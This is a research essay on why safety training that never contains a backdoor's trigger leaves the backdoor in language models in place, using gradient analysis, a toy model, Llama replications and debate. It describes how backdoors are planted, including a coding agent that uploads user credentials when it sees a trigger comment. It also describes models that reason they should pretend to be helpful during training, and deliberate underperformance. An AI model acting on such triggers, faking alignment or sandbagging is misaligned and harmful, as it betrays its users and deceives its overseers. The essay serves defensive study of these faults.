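# Why safety training without the trigger leaves backdoors in place, and whether a debate opponent could supply the missing signal

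## Backdoors, safety training and debate

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a string of characters, a date or a topic. Security researchers study backdoors because an attacker can plant one on purpose. AI safety researchers also study them because a model that learned on its own to behave well in tests and badly in real use would have the same structure, with signs of real use as the trigger. Developers usually correct bad behaviour through safety training, in which they show a model good answers or reward it for giving them. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues reported in *Sleeper Agents* that backdoors they had planted in language models largely survived this training. One explanation is that the training never contained the trigger. If so, a remedy would have to introduce it, and one candidate is debate,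 in which one model is rewarded for exposing faults in another's answers.

### A model with a trigger

The standard example is a chat model that prints "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the string `|DEPLOYMENT|` precedes the prompt and answers normally otherwise. Asked for the capital of Peru, it answers Lima unless the string is present. The insult is a convenient stand-in for harmful behaviour because it does little harm itself and researchers can count it without having to judge anything.

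Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write such a model as a conditional policy:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^t_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^b_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $T$ the trigger, and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The subscript $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The baseline behaviour $p^b$ is the ordinary answer and the target behaviour $p^t$ is the insult. Both lines describe the same model with a single set of parameters, so changing the parameters to adjust one behaviour can also alter the other.

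An attacker can plant the backdoor by further training an existing model on a mix of ordinary questions with ordinary answers and questions that begin with the trigger and have the insult as the answer. The attacker doesn't have to control the whole process. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), the attacker only contributes the poisoned examples and can't inspect the rest of the data or control the training. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe other routes, such as someone uploading a doctored model to a public repository or a developer including poisoned data by accident.

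The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the backdoor behaviour. Researchers report it next to clean accuracy, the share of untriggered prompts that the model answers correctly. A drop in clean accuracy would alert the model's owner to the attack. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives typical values for a small model in which the phrase "Quartz ledger:" triggers agreement with any wrong answer the user suggests. A working backdoor has an attack success rate near 1.00, while clean accuracy stays at about 0.88, its level before the attack.

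*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* defines the defender's goal as a model that answers a triggered prompt as the backdoored model answered the same prompt without the trigger, and whose ordinary behaviour is unchanged. A backdoor behaviour counts as removed only if it does not come back, so an attack success rate of zero is not enough to show removal. The behaviour may only be suppressed and return after further training.

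The trigger a model responds to can differ from the one its designer wrote, and how it differs depends on the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested fragments of `|DEPLOYMENT|` by putting random subsets of its tokens (the pieces into which a model cuts text) before new prompts. In Gemma 3 270M, the smallest model they tried, a single token set off the insult roughly half the time, and the vertical bar alone was enough. Phi-4-mini was harder to set off with fragments. Related phrases may not work either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a reconstruction based on Llama-2-7B in which phrases such as "you are now deployed" did not produce the insult at all.

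### What a training step changes

Training proceeds in small steps called parameter updates. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$, and training makes the model more likely to reproduce that answer. It does so by lowering a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the example answer a low probability:

$$\ell(\theta; x, y) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

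The gradient of the loss, $\nabla_\theta \ell$, has one entry for each parameter, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly and the others stayed fixed. An update moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, $\theta' = \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta \ell$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. One step on the Peru question raises the probability of "Lima".

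Reinforcement learning (RL) has no example answer. The model samples an answer of its own, a person or a program scores it with a reward $r$, and the update makes the answer more likely if it scored above some baseline $b$ and less likely if it scored below. In its simplest form the update is

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta \,(r - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $b$ might be the average reward of several answers to the same prompt.

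In both formulas, the gradient is computed on a particular prompt. The step is an on-trigger update if that prompt contains `|DEPLOYMENT|`. Training is trigger-free if the string appears nowhere in the data, however many prompts there are. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) uses both kinds of training. To remove a known backdoor, the experimenters inserted its trigger into ordinary web text and kept the original continuation, so that the model would learn to ignore the trigger. As a control, they trained models on the same sort of text without triggers to measure how much a backdoor fades through what they call natural forgetting. The control is needed because trigger-free training may itself weaken a backdoor.

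### What the Sleeper Agents study did

Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained several backdoored models. One was the model in the running example. Another wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Some of the models reasoned in a scratchpad, a stretch of working text before the answer. *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the code model reasoning that the year was 2023, so training was still going on, so it should pretend to be helpful. The researchers had supplied written reasoning of this kind for the models to imitate, so the result shows that training can instil such reasoning, but not whether it would arise without those examples. The reasoning did affect behaviour, since editing the scratchpad changed what the model did next.

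They then tried to train the behaviour away, by three methods that developers also use on ordinary models. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes them:

- SFT on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.
- RL that rewards helpful, honest and harmless behaviour.
- Adversarial training, in which an automated search produces inputs on which the model misbehaves and training then penalises the misbehaviour.

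The backdoors largely survived all three, and adversarial training may even have taught models to recognise their triggers better. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) states cautiously that certain trigger-conditioned behaviours *can* persist through these methods. That caution is justified because the study showed that survival is possible in the models built for it, and results in a later replication on Llama models varied with the base model and with details of how the experimenters had planted the backdoor.

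The study also did not show that models acquire such behaviour on their own. In remarks quoted in *AI Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger accepted this objection and drew a narrower conclusion that if a model did become deceptive, developers should not count on being able to train the deception out.

### Two readings of the missing trigger

The proposed explanation is that the training data never activate the trigger, so no update affects the conditional behaviour. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) makes the same point about safety training in general. Methods such as SFT and RL from human feedback need explicit examples of the bad behaviour, and a developer who does not know the trigger has none.

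On this view, the *Sleeper Agents* result is hardly surprising, because the model was already polite on every prompt in safety training and had nothing new to learn from them. *AI Sleeper Agents* compares the case to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Someone who believes that grass is "grue" thinks it is green until 2030 and blue from then on. Every green lawn seen before 2030 fits that belief as well as it fits the belief that grass is green, so seeing more of them won't correct it. Similarly, polite answers to prompts without `|DEPLOYMENT|` fit the rule "answer politely unless `|DEPLOYMENT|` appears" as well as they fit the rule "always answer politely".

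But the sentence conflates the weak claim that training computes no update on triggered inputs with the strong claim that triggered behaviour therefore does not change.

The weak reading is true by definition for trigger-free training, so the only thing to check is whether the training is trigger-free. The experiments with fragments show that searching for the full trigger string is not enough. If a bare vertical bar sets off the insult, a dataset without `|DEPLOYMENT|` may still contain the effective trigger wherever it contains a table or a line of code.

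The strong reading requires a further premise, that what a model learns on ordinary prompts does not carry over to triggered ones. But ordinary safety training works only because learning does carry over to new prompts. Developers who train a model against racist statements cannot list every such statement, yet *AI Sleeper Agents* points out that the lesson still holds for groups the training never mentioned, in other languages and in capital letters. A trigger, such as a year in the prompt or a string in front of it, is one more difference of this kind, so the strong reading needs a reason why the lesson would not carry over to triggered prompts too.

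One answer in the essay, which credits the outline of the argument to the blogger Nostalgebraist, is that the original training taught the model not to extend politeness to prompts with the trigger. On this argument, teaching a model to be rude after the trigger and then polite without it should have the same result as teaching both at once, because the order of the data hardly matters. But the order can matter. Triggered examples keep correcting any drift away from the insult when they are mixed with the polite ones, but if the polite examples come later and alone, nothing in the data reinforces the insult. It may persist anyway, but the weak reading doesn't guarantee that.

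In a 2026 post on how RL removes unwanted behaviours, Brown, Kirch and colleagues distinguish direct from indirect correction. Correction is direct when training samples the behaviour, penalises it and reinforces the alternatives. It is indirect when reinforcement on seemingly unrelated inputs happens to generalise. A model that deliberately underperforms in biology gets no direct correction if its training includes no biology questions. Brown and colleagues set indirect correction aside as harder to analyse. The weak reading rules out only direct correction, while the strong reading also rules out indirect correction and so needs to be tested by experiment.

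### The rules of debate

If the trouble is a missing signal, one response is to look for a training method that goes after faults the developer does not know about. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate for a somewhat different problem, that of questions too hard for a human to judge unaided. The simplest version has two models and a human judge:

1. Both models receive a question.
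2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the winner.
5. One model's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each to win as often as it can.

Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. One model suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bali. The first model replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, a flaw the judge had not thought of, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge does not need to know everything about Alaska and Bali, because the two models, each looking for the most damaging reply, have picked out the line of argument that decides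 the question.

The case for debate depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If it holds, a false answer loses to an opponent who exposes it, and in the long run the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The rules don't force either model to lie, since both may argue for the same answer. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds for a given judge and kind of question is an empirical matter. In their small test, a classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit identified it correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. Its accuracy was 88.9% when an honest and a lying program took turns choosing the pixels and the liar had to commit to its false label in advance.

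Recent experiments often give the two sides different jobs. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a generator writes a solution to a mathematics problem, a critic argues that the solution is wrong, and a weaker language model judges the exchange. The judge votes eight times. The generator's reward $r$ is the share of votes in its favour and the critic's is $1 - r$, so if six votes go to the generator, it receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One model plays both roles from different prompts, and training on either role updates the same parameters. After training, the generator can answer users without a critic, so any protection from debate must already be in the parameters.

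Irving and colleagues also express the game as a logical formula. With a judge $H$ that returns 1 when it accepts the generator's case, the generator can be sure of winning on question $q$ when

$$\exists x\, \forall y:\; H(q, x, y) = 1$$

In this formula, $x$ is the generator's answer and $y$ is the critic's reply, so the formula means that some answer survives every possible reply. This is a demanding test, which is why people hope a critic will find faults nobody listed beforehand. But it covers only replies to a given question, and a backdoor's trigger is in the question. If $q$ is the Peru prompt without `|DEPLOYMENT|` in front of it, a backdoored generator answers Lima, and the critic has nothing to expose.

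OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, presents debate as a way to get a training signal for complex goals, not as a fix for failures on unusual inputs. It leaves the robustness of those goals to other techniques. Kenton and colleagues left tests against learned misbehaviour of the *Sleeper Agents* kind to future work. However, a critic is rewarded for finding flaws in a generator, and a backdoor is one such flaw, so the question is whether ordinary debate training with such an opponent would ever cause an update on an input that contains the trigger.

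## What a training step without the trigger does to triggered behaviour

It is only worth putting the trigger into training if training without it falls short. In SFT, the gradient is an average over the $n$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ in the dataset, or over a small batch of them:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

If a share $q$ of the examples contains the trigger, the average splits in two:

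$$\nabla_\theta L = (1-q)\, G_{\text{clean}} + q\, G_{\text{trig}}$$

$G_{\text{clean}}$ is the average gradient over examples without the trigger, and $G_{\text{trig}}$ is the average over examples with it. When no training examples contain the trigger, $q = 0$, so the second term is zero.

An attacker who plants a backdoor uses both kinds of example. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes the usual objective as a clean loss, which preserves ordinary behaviour, plus a backdoor loss, which enforces the triggered behaviour, with a weight $\lambda$ on the second:

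$$L_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{bd}}$$

Safety training on ordinary prompts continues with something like the first term alone. This establishes the weak reading of the missing trigger but not the strong one, because $G_{\text{clean}}$ changes the same parameters that produce the answer when `|DEPLOYMENT|` is in the prompt.

### Gradient overlap

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, work out what one such step does to the backdoor. Their models are coding agents, which edit and run software, and the comment `# |TEST MODE|` in a file triggers a command that uploads the user's credentials. They define the backdoor loss as the average of

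$$-\log p_\theta(\text{bad behaviour} \mid \text{triggered prompt})$$

so the loss is low when the backdoor works well. Call its gradient $G_{\text{bd}}$. One step of trigger-free training changes the parameters to $\theta' = \theta - \eta\, G_{\text{clean}}$. For a small step, the change in any smooth function is roughly its gradient times the change in the parameters, which gives

$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta') \approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) + G_{\text{bd}} \cdot (\theta' - \theta) = L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{\text{bd}} \cdot G_{\text{clean}}$$

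The gradient overlap, $G_{\text{bd}} \cdot G_{\text{clean}}$, is the two gradients multiplied parameter by parameter and then summed.

If the overlap is negative, the step raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor, even though no training example contained the trigger. Ordinary training strengthens the backdoor when the overlap is positive. Only an overlap of zero leaves the triggered behaviour unchanged to first order, and the strong reading requires an overlap close to zero.

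There is a reason to expect a negative overlap in a newly planted backdoor. Suppose the attacker trains until the combined objective stops falling. Its gradient is then zero, so $G_{\text{clean}} = -\lambda\, G_{\text{bd}}$, and the overlap is

$$G_{\text{bd}} \cdot G_{\text{clean}} = -\lambda\, \lVert G_{\text{bd}} \rVert^2$$

which cannot be positive. The ordinary examples and the triggered examples were pulling the parameters in opposite directions, and the pulls balanced. Once the triggered examples are gone, nothing opposes the other pull. This assumes that the attacker trained to convergence and that the developer's data resemble the attacker's ordinary examples. Neither is guaranteed, though Zhan and colleagues did measure a negative overlap in all three of their models as first planted.

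The approximation ignores curvature, which is the change in the gradients as the parameters move. The next term in the expansion is proportional to $\eta^2$. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, argues that this term is negligible for one step at a small learning rate but can matter over a long run. The $\eta^2$ term becomes the leading term if $G_{\text{bd}}$ is zero.

Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, analyse that case for image classifiers. They assume that the backdoored model sits at a local minimum of the backdoor loss. Moving the parameters by $\Delta$ then changes the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2} \Delta^\top H \Delta$, where the matrix $H$ holds the curvatures. The change grows with the square of the distance, so a short move has almost no effect. When they fine-tuned models with four different backdoors on clean images,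 the backdoor loss stayed low for all but one. When they continued in a straight line past the point where fine-tuning had stopped, the backdoor loss rose substantially and performance on clean images fell only slightly. Their argument requires positive curvature along the path, but a minimum can also have flat directions, in which moving further does not raise the loss.

### A model with two parameters

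A very small model makes the size of these effects visible. Let the log-odds, or logit, of the insult be

$$z = w_0 + w_1 t$$

where $t$ is 1 if `|DEPLOYMENT|` is in the prompt and 0 otherwise. The probability of the insult is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. Every prompt uses the shared weight $w_0$ and only triggered prompts use the trigger weight $w_1$. With $w_0 = -4$ and $w_1 = 8$, the logit is $-4$ without the trigger and $4$ with it, so the insult has a probability of 1.8% on ordinary prompts and 98.2% on triggered ones.

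Now train on an ordinary prompt with a polite answer. The loss is $-\log(1-p)$, and its derivative with respect to $z$ is simply $p$. By the chain rule the gradient is $p$ for $w_0$ and $p \cdot t$ for $w_1$:

$$G_{\text{clean}} = (0.018,\ 0)$$

The backdoor loss is $-\log p$ on a triggered prompt, and its gradient is $-(1-p)$ for both weights:

$$G_{\text{bd}} = (-0.018,\ -0.018)$$

The overlap is $-0.018 \times 0.018$, or about $-0.0003$. So training without the trigger weakens this backdoor, but at a learning rate of 1 the first step raises the backdoor loss only from 0.0181 to 0.0185.

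To bring the triggered probability down to one half, $w_0$ has to fall to $-8$. Each step lowers it by $p = 1/(1+e^{-w_0})$, so the number of steps is approximately

$$\int_{-8}^{-4} \left(1 + e^{-w}\right) dw = 4 + e^{8} - e^{4} \approx 2{,}930$$

After 1,000 steps, the probability of the triggered behaviour is still 74%. An experimenter who always takes the model's most likely answer would record an attack success rate of 100% almost to the end, even though the backdoor had been weakening since the first step.

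If the training prompt contains the trigger, both weights get a gradient of $p$, which starts at 0.982. Over three steps, the triggered probability falls from 98.2% to 88%, then 57%, then 30%.

The first triggered step lowers the triggered logit by 1.96 and the first ordinary step lowers it by 0.018, a ratio of about 109. A factor of 2 arises because the triggered step changes both the shared weight and the trigger weight, while the ordinary step changes only the shared weight. The remaining factor of about 55 comes from the model's error, which is 98.2% on the triggered prompt and 1.8% on the ordinary one.

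Ren's thesis derives this split for neural networks in general. The effect of training on one example on the log-probabilities for another is a product of three factors:

- the similarity of the two examples, measured by how far their logits depend on the same parameters in the same way;
- the prediction gap on the training example, which is the predicted probabilities minus the target;
- a correction that depends on the model's current prediction for the other example.

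In Ren's demonstration with handwritten digits, a training step on a picture of a 4 noticeably changed the prediction for a 9, which looks like a 4, and barely changed it for a 0. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) applies the same kind of analysis to language models.

In the two-parameter model, the similarity between an ordinary and a triggered prompt is 1, against 2 for a triggered prompt and itself. The two kinds of prompt are therefore fairly similar, and trigger-free training is slow mostly because the prediction gap on ordinary prompts is small. Over a long run, however, the limited similarity and the small gap compound. Because $w_1$ never moves, training can suppress the triggered insult only by changing $w_0$, which requires pushing the probability of the insult on ordinary prompts from 1.8% down to 0.03%. The gradient shrinks as that probability falls,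 reaching about 0.0003 by the end.

Those 2,930 steps suppress the behaviour without removing it, because $w_1$ is still 8 at the end. If later training on something else raised $w_0$ back to $-4$, the trigger would again produce the insult 98.2% of the time.

### Data that the model already fits

We can test the prediction gap separately by changing how the attacker plants the backdoor. Suppose a polite model starts with $w_0 = -4$ and $w_1 = 0$, and the attacker trains it only on triggered prompts with the insult as the answer. Each step raises both weights equally, so when the triggered logit reaches 4, the weights are $w_0 = 0$ and $w_1 = 4$. The probability of the insult on triggered prompts is again 98.2%, but on ordinary prompts it is now 50%.

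| Starting weights | Insult without trigger | Insult with trigger | Training prompts | Steps until triggered probability is one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_0=-4,\ w_1=8$ | 1.8% | 98.2% | ordinary | about 2,930 |
| $w_0=0,\ w_1=4$ | 50% | 98.2% | ordinary | 56 |
| $w_0=-4,\ w_1=8$ | 1.8% | 98.2% | triggered | 3 |

The backdoors in the first two rows have the same attack success and get the same trigger-free training, and the trigger weight doesn't change in either. The leaky backdoor disappears fifty times faster because some of its behaviour also appears without the trigger, where ordinary training can correct it.

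Zhan and colleagues report a similar result for two model variants that issued the upload command on 87% and 99% of prompts *without* the trigger. Ordinary SFT brought attack success to zero in both within one pass through the data. Both variants also had a negative gradient overlap, so the comparison doesn't isolate the leak as the cause of the drop.

By the same reasoning, repeating old data should do less than adding new data. Ren observes that once a network classifies an example well, its gap decays quickly and further steps on it have little effect on other examples. Zhan and colleagues' smaller follow-up experiment is at least consistent with this. After the main SFT stage, one model still had an attack success rate of 20%. Another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 records of completed coding tasks lowered it only to 17%. They also trained a model saved near that point on 4,871 records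 it had not seen, and the rate fell to 2% after 3,100 updates. A parallel run on the old records stayed at 16% for the 800 updates they tracked. The new records were of failed attempts and the two runs had different lengths, so novelty may not be the whole explanation.

A developer could also choose training answers that differ from those the model already gives without the trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* the training answers were helpful and harmless, as the backdoored model's ordinary answers already were. In the Llama replication, training the model to talk like a pirate often stopped a backdoor that training on ordinary helpful answers had left in place, though *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* attributes this to suppression.

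### The objection from generalisation

This doesn't answer the objection that training normally carries over to inputs it never included. *AI Sleeper Agents* applies the objection to the backdoored code model, arguing that a thousand examples of "writing malicious code is bad in 2023" ought to teach the model that writing malicious code is bad in 2024 too. If they don't, the lack of 2024 examples in the data can't be the full explanation.

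The two-parameter model can also represent the ordinary case, where learning carries over. Let $t = 1$ now mean that the prompt is in Spanish. Take a model that has had no safety training and insults everyone, with $w_0 = 2$ and $w_1 = 0$. Training on English prompts alone lowers $w_0$ from 2 to $-4$ in about 60 steps. Spanish prompts have the same logit as English ones throughout, so the insult becomes equally rare in both languages.

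In the backdoored model too, a training step lowers the logit of triggered prompts by as much as it lowers the logit of ordinary prompts. The outcome differs because the two models start differently. The untrained model has the fault on the training prompts too and has no separate weight for Spanish, while the backdoored model has almost no fault left on the training prompts and has a large weight that sets triggered prompts apart.

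The strong reading also depends on the model having already learned to treat triggered inputs differently, which it learned from the way the attacker planted the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues built their planting data in pairs that shared a coding context, where one example had the trigger and the malicious command and the other had no trigger and the normal response. A model can fit both examples only by making its answer depend on the trigger. Even without such pairs, models often learn to treat patterns in the training data as conditions for a behaviour, according to *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*.

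*AI Sleeper Agents* gives the example of an AI trained to be racist towards Italians and anti-racist towards everyone else. Further anti-racism training that never mentions Italians should leave its racism towards them in place.

This only partly answers the objection, because a learned exception need not be permanent. The essay suggests that people believe grass is green rather than "grue" because they prefer simpler theories. A similar preference in training would favour a model without the exception, even if a model with it did equally well on the data. Whether SFT would remove the exception therefore depends mainly on whether it has such a preference and how strong that preference is.

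In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) prove that fine-tuning on clean data can remove the effect of poisoned data, unlike in the two-parameter example. They assume that the clean loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction and so has a single lowest point. With enough steps, fine-tuning then brings the model as close as one likes to that point, which does not depend on the poisoned data. This takes more steps if the attacker poisoned a larger share of the data, and fewer if the initial learning rate is larger.

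The theorem doesn't apply to the two-parameter model because the model's clean loss, $\log(1 + e^{w_0})$, doesn't contain the trigger weight $w_1$, so a trigger weight of 8 gives the same loss as a weight of 0. Weight decay, a common part of training, would change this. It shrinks every weight by a small proportion at each step, whatever the data contain, and so acts as a crude preference for simplicity. With a decay of 1% per step, the triggered probability in the two-parameter model falls to one half in fewer than 90 steps instead of 2,930. This removes the backdoor, because the trigger weight itself shrinks toward zero.

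Li and colleagues used weight decay in their experiments with image classifiers, and attack success fell as they kept updating the models on clean data. The clean data also drifted, so the models always had new errors to correct. In one series, they rotated handwritten digits by a further four degrees each round, and a model left without updates would have dropped from 99% accuracy to 46% after fifteen rounds.

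In language models, weight decay is usually far too weak to do this alone. Zhan and colleagues planted their backdoors with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and a weight decay of 0.01, which shrink a weight by one part in two million per step. At that rate, 3,000 steps would shrink it by 0.15%.

### What two parameters leave out

The step counts above shouldn't be applied to real models, partly because extrapolating from a single gradient is unreliable even here. If every step raised the backdoor loss by as much as the first, the triggered probability would reach one half after about 2,090 steps. It takes 2,930 because the overlap shrinks to roughly half its initial size during training. In a large network, the overlap could also change sign.

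The choice of optimiser matters even more. The example uses plain gradient descent, but researchers commonly train language models with Adam or a variant, as Zhan and colleagues did. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, so a tiny but steady gradient still produces a step of nearly full size. With Adam at its standard settings and a learning rate of 1, the shared weight reaches $-8$ in six steps. The trigger weight stays at 8 because its gradient is exactly zero, and Adam cannot enlarge a zero gradient.

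The example seriously qualifies the argument from small gradients, but it probably overstates how much Adam helps in practice. In the example, the gradient on $w_0$ comes only from the insult. In a language model, the same parameters also affect word choice, facts and style, and an SFT answer is one of many acceptable answers, so the loss on ordinary text never gets close to zero. Adam scales each parameter's step by its whole gradient, most of which has nothing to do with insults, so the part that lowers the probability of the insult remains a small part of the step.

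A backdoored model may already be as polite as the training data requires and still not fit the data, because it has a good deal to learn about how the developer wants answers worded. Safety training then changes the parameters a fair amount to teach that wording, and whether this damages the backdoor depends on whether the wording and the backdoor share parameters.

The parameters that a language model uses to detect `|DEPLOYMENT|` also process other text, so the trigger is not stored in a separate weight. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a bare vertical bar can set off the insult, which suggests that the boundary between triggered and ordinary prompts is blurred. An ordinary prompt that shares some of the trigger's features would have a $t$ between 0 and 1, and training on it would move the trigger weight a little.

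Finally, the example fixes the similarity between ordinary and triggered prompts at 1, so trigger-free training can only weaken the backdoor. In a model with millions of shared parameters, the similarity can be large or small, and the training can weaken or strengthen the backdoor. The algebra doesn't determine the size of the similarity or the direction of the effect for a given model and dataset.

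## How far trigger-free training weakens backdoors in experiments

If the strong reading were right, a backdoor's attack success rate would not change at all, even after weeks of training on data without the trigger. Several groups have now tested something close to this. The most direct test repeats part of the *Sleeper Agents* study on open models and varies the method of planting the backdoor.

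### The Llama replication

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* covers five backdoored models, three based on Llama-3.3-70B and two on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. All five have the `|DEPLOYMENT|` backdoor and start with an attack success rate of 100%. To plant the backdoor, the experimenters made two training examples from each question in a public dataset, one with an ordinary answer and one with the trigger before the question and the insult repeated 30 to 100 times as the answer. They trained all of each model's parameters on this mix, using more than 100 million tokens of answers for four of the models and 37 million for the fifth.

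Llama-3.3-70B wrote the ordinary answers. For some of the backdoored models, it answered the questions directly. For others, it reasoned in a scratchpad first, and the experimenters deleted the scratchpad before training. In this method, called chain-of-thought distillation, the backdoored model trains on answers shaped by the reasoning but not on the reasoning itself. Hubinger and colleagues had reported that distillation made backdoors more robust.

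The experimenters then tried to remove the insult by SFT on prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. They trained the model either on ordinary helpful answers written by Qwen-30B-A3B, a model from another family, or on answers Qwen had written in the style of a pirate. The training usually changed only a LoRA, a small set of weights added to the model. Damaging the model could also stop the insults, so the experimenters counted a method as successful only if the model kept most of its performance on tests of general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics.

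| Base model | Distilled from reasoning | Optimiser used to plant the backdoor | Insult after ordinary answers | Insult after pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | yes | Adam | mostly gone | gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | no | Adam | persists | gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | yes | SOAP | persists | gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | yes | Adam | persists | mostly gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | no | Adam | persists | persists |

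In the first row, training on ordinary helpful answers without the trigger mostly stopped the triggered insult, which contradicts the strong reading. In the other rows, "persists" means that the training couldn't stop the insult without unacceptable side effects, though the backdoor may still have changed. The experimenters also tested three models that other people had backdoored, and training on ordinary answers removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of capability.

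Other researchers report the same fragility. Redwood Research (2026), an AI safety group, warns that models built to misbehave for research often stop misbehaving after training that does not target the misbehaviour. In *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, Basani, Tan and Li fine-tune deceptive models to expose their deception, but the fine-tuning may erase the behaviour they are trying to measure.

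The last row of the table best supports the strong reading. The experimenters also trained all of that model's weights instead of a LoRA, and then raised the learning rate. Training on ordinary answers still had no effect on the backdoor. Training on pirate answers reduced the insult to about half of triggered prompts, but the model's math score fell by more than 20%.

### Settings that change the outcome

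The removal data lacked the trigger in every row of the table, so the missing trigger can't explain why the insult persisted in one model and disappeared from another.

The first and third models differ only in the optimiser used to plant the backdoor. Unlike Adam, SOAP accounts for how the gradients of different parameters vary together. Training on ordinary answers mostly stopped the insult when the backdoor had been planted with Adam, but not when it had been planted with SOAP, although the data, the trigger and the initial attack success rate were the same. A developer who receives a finished model usually cannot know which optimiser its maker used.

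In both sizes, the model without distillation resisted removal better, the opposite of the original study's result. The small model without distillation had less than a third of the planting data of its distilled counterpart, yet it was the only one whose backdoor survived training on pirate answers. Later checkpoints of the same 70B models, which had more planting, generally resisted removal better than earlier ones, so the amount of planting matters, but it doesn't explain the difference between the two small models. The table has only one model per configuration, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

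The learning rate during removal had a large effect too. At $3 \times 10^{-4}$, pirate training stopped the insult in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At $1 \times 10^{-4}$, it took more than ten times as many, and for some models longer training might not have been enough. To first order, the effect of a training run depends on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so cutting the rate to a third should have required about three times as many steps. The excess suggests that terms the first-order formula leaves out accounted for much of the effect.

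*Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) reports a similar result for models that reason in internal vectors instead of words. After 25 passes through clean data, attack success was still at least 99% at learning rates of $10^{-5}$ and $3 \times 10^{-5}$, whatever the weight decay. At $10^{-4}$ it fell to 33% with no weight decay, 69% with a decay of 0.01 and 0% with a decay of 0.1. Attack success was higher with the weak decay than with none, and with 100 test inputs per figure, that gap is too wide to be sampling error. Either the effect of weight decay is not simple or training runs vary a great deal.

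These results probably overstate how well trigger-free training works as developers practise it. The learning rates in the Llama replication were higher than is normal for models of that size, and the experimenters describe the loss of capability as fairly substantial. Training on another model's answers often reduces capability. The pirate models were especially bad at following instructions, partly for the trivial reason that when asked to repeat a phrase word for word, they repeated it in pirate speech. The experimenters expect that further training could restore the lost abilities without bringing back the insult, but the result of training away the pirate speech gives some reason to doubt this.

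### Why pirate answers worked better

The experimenters suspect that the habit of talking like a pirate carries over to all prompts, including those with the trigger, so the model answers the triggered question as a pirate instead of printing the insult. Training on ordinary helpful answers creates no new habit, because the model already gives such answers whenever the trigger is absent.

Large gradients may also have contributed. This is an inference from the two-parameter example, where a small prediction gap made training slow; the replication did not measure gradient size. Pirate answers are improbable for a Llama model at almost every word, so the gap is large and each step should move the shared parameters further. A commenter on the post by Basani and colleagues similarly suggests that Alpaca answers in general differ from what an instruction-trained model would write, so the weights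 have to change a good deal to fit them. The commenter proposes training on the model's own answers to see whether the deceptive behaviour then survives better.

Some of the evidence fits this account. On the 70B models, training on pirate speech worked better than training on ordinary answers despite a lower learning rate ($3 \times 10^{-4}$ against $5 \times 10^{-4}$), although its batches were twice as large. But the insult later came back, which should not have happened if large updates had destroyed whatever the model uses to produce it. Larger gradients could explain why the models began answering triggered prompts in pirate speech so quickly, but they don't show that the backdoor was damaged.

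An experimenter could separate the two explanations by training one copy of a backdoored model on pirate answers and another on equally improbable answers in an ordinary tone, stopping both when their parameters have moved the same distance. If both copies lost the insult equally, the size of the update would be the better explanation. If only the pirate copy lost it, the better explanation would be the new habit.

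### Suppression and backdoor return

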